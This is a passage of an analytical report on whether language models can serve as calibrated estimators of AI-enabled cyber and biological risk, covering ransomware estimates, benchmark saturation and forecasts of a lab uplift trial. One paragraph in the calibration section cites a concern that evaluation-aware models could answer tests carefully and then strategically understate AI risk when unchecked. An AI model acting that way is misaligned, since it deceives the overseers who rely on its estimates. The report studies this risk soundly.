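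- If the difficulty ranking is wrong, the same task should get a low figure for most risk factors.

Showing the estimator all the levels together would hide these differences. The resulting curve would look more sensible without necessarily being more accurate.

### The ransom question

One disagreement in the ransomware study turned out to have little to do with AI. The briefing said that victims who pay a ransom pay $550,000 on average, and that 30% of victims pay. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. A respondent could start from $550,000, the average among those who pay, or multiply it by the payment rate to include those who pay nothing:

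0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas in each of the two estimator panels started from $165,000. Both panels' medians were therefore below the experts' figure at every level of AI capability. At all but the highest level, they were also below the briefing's $550,000 for attackers without AI. This would have looked like severe underestimation to anyone who saw only the results.

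Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. All five GPT-5.1 personas had noticed the ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.1's personas had used the $165,000 figure in their reasoning but left it out of their written explanations, so those explanations alone would not have revealed the problem. They then reran the question, specifying that it meant the amount paid when a victim does pay. At the lowest level of AI capability, all ten personas answered within 6% of $550,000.

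| Median first estimate, in thousands of dollars | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, clear wording | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, clear wording | 575 | 1,000 |

The personas that started from $165,000 did not give the answer the researchers wanted, but they arguably followed the original wording more closely than the humans did. Scoring them against the human median would have penalized them for reading the question literally.

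A gap between an estimator and experts therefore doesn't show miscalibration by itself. The modeller first has to check that both answered the same question. How the gap changes with capability can then help explain it. Under the original wording, GPT-5.1's median stayed between 29% and 35% of the human median at all five levels of capability, which suggests a different starting value. Under the clear wording, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates went from 5% above the human ones at the first level to 33% above at the last. This suggests that the model and the humans differed on how much AI helps.

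The case also shows that a model can agree with experts by accident. For the most capable AI, Claude Opus 4.1's estimate was $175,000 below the experts' under the original wording and $250,000 above it under the clear wording. Under the original wording, the low starting value had partly offset the steep increase, so removing the misunderstanding made the disagreement larger.

The same ambiguity may have affected SaferAI's own comparison. Its estimator gave quantities up to 70% lower than the experts did, and $165,000 is exactly 70% lower than $550,000. This match is worth checking, though it could be a coincidence, and the ambiguity would not explain low estimates for the number of attackers.

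Rerunning a question is cheap, since the whole ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. However, Lorenz and Fritz reworded only the question with a conspicuous gap between the estimator's and the experts' answers, and a misreading is just as possible where the answers agree. A researcher who kept rewording questions until the estimator matched the experts would also no longer be testing the estimator. It is safer to settle the wording before seeing either side's answers.

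Human experts need clear wording as much as estimators do. Participants in the malware pilot asked how well defended the target was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering under slightly different assumptions.

### Same reasons, different numbers

The estimators disagreed about the number of attackers, and wording does not explain why. The baseline was 10 groups. In the first round, before any discussion, GPT-5.1's personas gave an average of 12 for the least capable AI and Claude Opus 4.1's gave 17. For the most capable AI, the averages were 27 and 176. Discussion within each panel therefore did not cause the gap.

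Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort 1,862 written explanations, from humans and estimators, by the kinds of argument they contained. In the final round, every explanation the two estimators gave for these estimates named a non-technical limit on growth, such as law enforcement, a saturated market, or the capacity of the groups that rent out ransomware.

The estimates differed in how much AI could increase the number of groups before it reached those limits. GPT-5.1 compared an AI that solves the whole benchmark to a "near-senior automated exploit assistant" and multiplied the number of groups by about 2.7. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects" and multiplied it by about 18. The first description suggests better tools for existing criminals, and the second suggests many new criminals. But the claim that law enforcement will limit growth is compatible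 with either 27 groups or 176.

In the malware pilot, the two human groups gave different reasons, which show what they disagreed about. Here the stated reasons don't explain the disagreement, and they explained little in the study as a whole. After Lorenz and Fritz accounted for the question and the panel, the kinds of argument in an explanation accounted for only another 1.8% of the variation in estimated uplift. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying estimate is right.

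A modeller could ask about the limit directly by having the estimators say how many groups have the motive for ransomware but lack the skill, and how many of those would stay in business despite the police and market pressures. Nobody can observe these numbers either, but the answers would show where the estimators disagree.

The human experts also disagreed with each other on this question. Their final median estimate was 30 groups, close to GPT-5.1's 27, but their first-round average was 52 because some experts gave much higher figures. Whether GPT-5.1 seems to agree with the experts therefore depends partly on whether one compares it with the final median or the first-round average.

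### Sea-level rise

To test the method outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The questions covered Greenland and two parts of Antarctica, four dates from 2050 to 2300, and two warming scenarios. The estimators resembled the specialists in that their ranges widened for later dates and stronger warming, and extended further above the central estimate than below it.

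The central estimates matched less well. For 2050 under strong warming, both estimators gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the experts gave 120. Disagreement between base models is a useful warning sign in the ransomware study, but it would not have revealed this gap, because the base models agreed with each other. For 2300, GPT-5.1 was still at about half the experts' figure, Claude Opus 4.1 was close to it, and the two estimators differed by a factor of 2.6.

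The 2019 study is older than both models, so its results may be in their training data. For this reason, Lorenz and Fritz treat the comparison as a supplement to the cyber studies. Leakage from the training data would tend to pull the estimators towards the published figures, which makes any agreement suspect, but it can't easily explain why both gave only half the published figure for 2050.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 measurements of the ice sheets made after the original study. Its median forecasts fell by 11 to 28%, including a drop from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for 2300 under strong warming. The new measurements covered only two to five years and differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet, less than their margin of error. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the revision was the right size, and a cut of one fifth in a forecast for 2300 seems large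 for so little evidence.

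## Whether calibration on benchmarks carries over to real risk factors

Researchers test estimators on benchmark scores so that they can use them on quantities nobody can measure. This relies on an argument with two premises:

1. The estimator is calibrated when it predicts benchmark scores.
2. Predicting benchmark scores resembles estimating a risk factor in the respects that affect calibration.

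An estimator that is calibrated on benchmarks is probably calibrated on a real risk factor too, if the two tasks are similar enough. Lorenz and Fritz provide good evidence of calibration on benchmarks, at least when the estimator predicts success rates and can see many other agents' scores. It is much less certain that the two tasks are similar enough.

### How a risk factor differs from a score

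In both tasks, the estimator judges how well an AI handles technical security work and gives a number. An estimator that generally overrates AI would probably do so in both, so a benchmark test could reveal this bias.

A risk question comes with a single baseline instead of the list of measured scores that comes with a benchmark question. SaferAI's risk factors also concern criminals who use AI, whereas a benchmark score shows what an AI achieves on its own. Those criminals may ask the AI for the wrong thing or fail to notice bad advice.

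In biology, the gap between benchmark scores and real-world help turned out to be large. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, with language models, people with limited training can match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks. But when novices had to do laboratory work, language models did not measurably raise the share who completed it. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, which happen on computers. Still, an estimator that predicts AI scores well can judge this gap poorly.

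Risk questions also often concern an AI more capable than any that exists. On CyberGym, Lorenz and Fritz found the largest deviation in the highest bin, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the estimator's list. This finding rests on very little data, but it comes from the situation that most resembles a question about future AI.

The estimator may also be able to tell a test from a real question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that as language models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. Such a model could answer a calibration test carefully and then understate the risk from AI when no one can check. Lorenz and Fritz did not test for this. Researchers could make this behavior harder by mixing questions with known answers among the real ones, in the same format, and by using estimators from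 several companies.

### Adaptation, missing steps and open-ended quantities

Defenders patch flaws and attackers switch methods, but a benchmark's software stays the same when an agent attacks it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current risk models represent one likely attack path against one assumed set of defences. An estimator can be accurate under those assumptions and still predict next year's damage poorly. Suppose AI raises the success rate of a step from 25% to 40% against today's defences, and defenders then introduce measures that stop a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded. The rate falls to 30%, so the uplift is a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.6.

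The estimator may have answered the question correctly, and modellers could ask a language model again with little effort whenever defences change. But the experts whose workshop led to the report worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks. Someone also still has to predict how defenders will respond, and an estimator's record on benchmarks doesn't show that it can do this.

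Benchmarks also omit parts of an attack, such as deceiving an employee. The workshop report recommends benchmarks tailored to particular risk scenarios. It also suggests checking how much the total risk changes when one factor varies, because an error in that factor matters less if the total barely changes. For a step with a baseline success rate of 85%, an error has little effect, since AI can raise the rate by a factor of at most 1.18. But if a phishing step could plausibly succeed either 20% or 40% of the time, using the higher figure doubles the total.

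The problem is worse for counts and damages, because their errors aren't limited by a 100% ceiling as errors in a success rate are. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did well on benchmarks, but they estimated 27 and 175 ransomware groups, respectively, for the most capable AI, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. Good calibration on success rates therefore doesn't guarantee good estimates of counts.

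Researchers can test estimators on other counts and amounts whose values they know. Qin and Andriushchenko did this with numerical forecasting questions and found low coverage for large quantities, which gives little reason to trust an estimator's range for yearly damage.

### When the best systems reach full marks

SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because AI systems at the time were far from solving them. This is no longer true of Cybench. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's cyber tests, gives scores of 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks and no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym's tasks in June 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 83.1% ten months later.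 The BountyBench scores that Lorenz and Fritz collected are older.

| Benchmark | Highest score | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% (35 of the 40 tasks) | April 2026 |
| CyberGym | 83.1% | April 2026 |
| BountyBench, patching | 90% | December 2025 |
| BountyBench, exploitation | 67.5% | December 2025 |
| BountyBench, detection | 12.5% | December 2025 |

Lorenz and Fritz list Claude Opus 4.6 at 93% on Cybench rather than 100%, perhaps because the testers ran different tasks. This 7-point gap is larger than GPT-5.1's average error on the benchmark.

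A perfect score sets only a lower limit on capability. In the general capability formula, a system that solves 99% of Cybench-like tasks and one that solves 99.9% are 2.3 units apart, the same distance as between scores of 50% and 91%. But the 99% and 99.9% systems would both usually solve all 35 Cybench tasks, and a risk model that uses only Cybench would then assign them the same risk.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on even the longest tasks in UK AISI's own set of short cyber tasks, so the upper error bars on their estimated ability are very large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability where both models score close to 100%.

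Saturation also makes the calibration test too easy. If nearly every agent scores between 95% and 100%, an estimator that always answers 98% will have a tiny error even if it has no skill.

A harder test may be only a temporary remedy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network distinguishes these two models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may not distinguish between their successors. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Each replacement also requires new risk estimates, and an estimator calibrated on Cybench puzzles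 may not be calibrated on attacks against a whole network.

### How much a good result should count

Lorenz and Fritz treat calibration on benchmarks as only a necessary condition, which is a weaker claim than the argument at the start of this section. They use their tests to rule out estimators that fail, and say explicitly that none of the tests can give final proof.

Failing on benchmarks doesn't strictly rule out good estimates of every risk factor. A criminologist might estimate the number of ransomware groups well without being able to predict a single Cybench score. The test also needs a threshold for failing, which Lorenz and Fritz don't specify. They conclude that their method passes even though all five estimators were detectably miscalibrated on CyberGym, presumably because the errors were only 2 to 5 points.

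Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should raise confidence. Call an estimator "good" if it is reliable on the risk factor and "poor" if it isn't. Then

odds of good after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | poor)

Suppose we start at 50% and good estimators pass 95% of the time. The result depends heavily on how often poor ones pass too.

| Poor estimators that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
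|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

Nobody has measured how much of an estimator's success on benchmarks comes from skills that don't help it estimate real risk factors, but the share is probably high in the experiment that hides one score at a time. An estimator can do well in that experiment by ranking familiar AI models, which helps little in judging an attack step. Both frontier estimators did well on benchmarks, but at least one was far off on the number of ransomware groups. A test that gives the estimator few or no other scores on the target benchmark would be harder to pass without the relevant skill.

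Passing on three benchmarks doesn't justify applying the rule three times, because the results may not be independent. An estimator that succeeds on Cybench because it can rank AI models will succeed on CyberGym for the same reason.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The closest thing to a real check is the randomised trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over 39 four-hour sessions, 76 novices could use only the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

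Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these two shares. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives the median answers. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
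|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both percentages, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups are small, but this order held in more than three quarters of the samples the institute redrew from the data.

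Risk models use the ratio, however, and on that measure the virologists were closest, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters expected. The trial's own ratio is very uncertain because only nine people completed all three tasks. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the overall medians. The trial does exclude the forecast of 27%, since four successes among 77 people give a Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%.

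Language models may still have helped participants in the trial. The group with language models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, including 69% compared with 55% for growing cells, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the fact, they estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the three core tasks, again with a wide interval. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, but the evidence that they overestimated the ratio is weaker.

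All the forecasters were human, and the institute's article mentions no forecast by a language model, so the trial provides no direct evidence about estimators. It does show that experts can be far from the truth on this kind of question, which is a reason not to judge estimators mainly by whether they agree with experts. It would still be easy to test whether language models can forecast the trial's result. The training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ends before the trial began, so without web access neither could know the result.

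*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the opposite mistake. Its median respondent expected that language models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the researchers then found that models had already done so. The two studies used different questions and different groups of respondents, but people seem to have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical help. If an estimator had the same tendencies, raising all its estimates because its benchmark predictions were too low would make its uplift estimates worse.

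### What further trials could add

The result applies to the AI of mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They think future trials could find more uplift. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that, in a repeat of the trial, 7% of the group with language models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

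Repeat trials would let estimators register predictions in advance. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running them about twice a year. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. At two trials a year, measuring calibration would take a long time, even though each trial has several outcomes to predict.

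Cheaper experiments may help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A similar experiment with hacking tasks would give evidence on attempts per attacker, because a criminal who works 1.8 times as fast could make up to 1.8 times as many attempts.

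A trial is still only a substitute for the real risk. The organiser points out that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped with troubleshooting. Estimating risk from a trial result also takes judgement. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which language models raised success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Under the risk equation, it would have risen fivefold, in proportion to the success rate. The smaller increase makes sense, partly because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using AI.

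### The record on events that resolve

Forecasts of public events provide far more data than trials. On Prophet Arena, the set of prediction-market questions that Yang and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than the market prices, so language models can produce well-calibrated probabilities for at least some questions outside benchmarks.

Results on other kinds of question are less encouraging. The ranges in Qin and Andriushchenko's numerical forecasts were too narrow. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 tasks to test whether language models could predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time, depending on the model, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most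 predictable. Sehwag and colleagues contrast this strong calibration with the models' weaker calibration.

Part of the variation may come from the studies' different models and methods, but the results still suggest that calibration depends on the kind of question. Most Prophet Arena questions concern sports, where a forecaster can draw on thousands of similar past matches. Predicting a new experiment is more like estimating a risk factor, because both require reasoning about a mechanism with few close precedents. Some habits, such as starting from a base rate and avoiding extreme answers, should help with all of these questions. But a good record on sports questions is weak evidence that a model can judge how much a hypothetical AI would help a crime group.

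### What the risk modellers ask for

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is based on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors work at SaferAI. Some participants worried that so little evidence supports using language models as estimators. Many still wanted to find out whether the models work, because people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are rare and expensive. Comparing different language models ranks above comparing prompts in the report's list of research priorities, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the base model matters more than the persona.

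The report is more sceptical about the benchmarks themselves, which it describes as most useful for showing that a capability exists and insufficient for showing how likely or how harmful its use would be. SaferAI's researchers think their reliance on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation. When they presented their nine cyber models, they had not compared them with real incident data. Incident data would be an imperfect check, because damage figures vary widely between sources and investigators often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. As AI spreads, attacks made without it will also become harder to find and use as a baseline.

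The report therefore recommends testing parts of a risk model with randomised trials. For example, researchers could measure how much unrestricted access to an AI improves novice hackers' performance on a challenge, and compare the result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. This would test an estimator on cybersecurity uplift, which none of the benchmark experiments do.

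How accurate an estimator must be depends on its use. Two risk models can disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. An estimator that overstated the damage threefold in every scenario would still be good enough for a company choosing between safeguards, but not for a regulator deciding whether the risk exceeds a legal limit.
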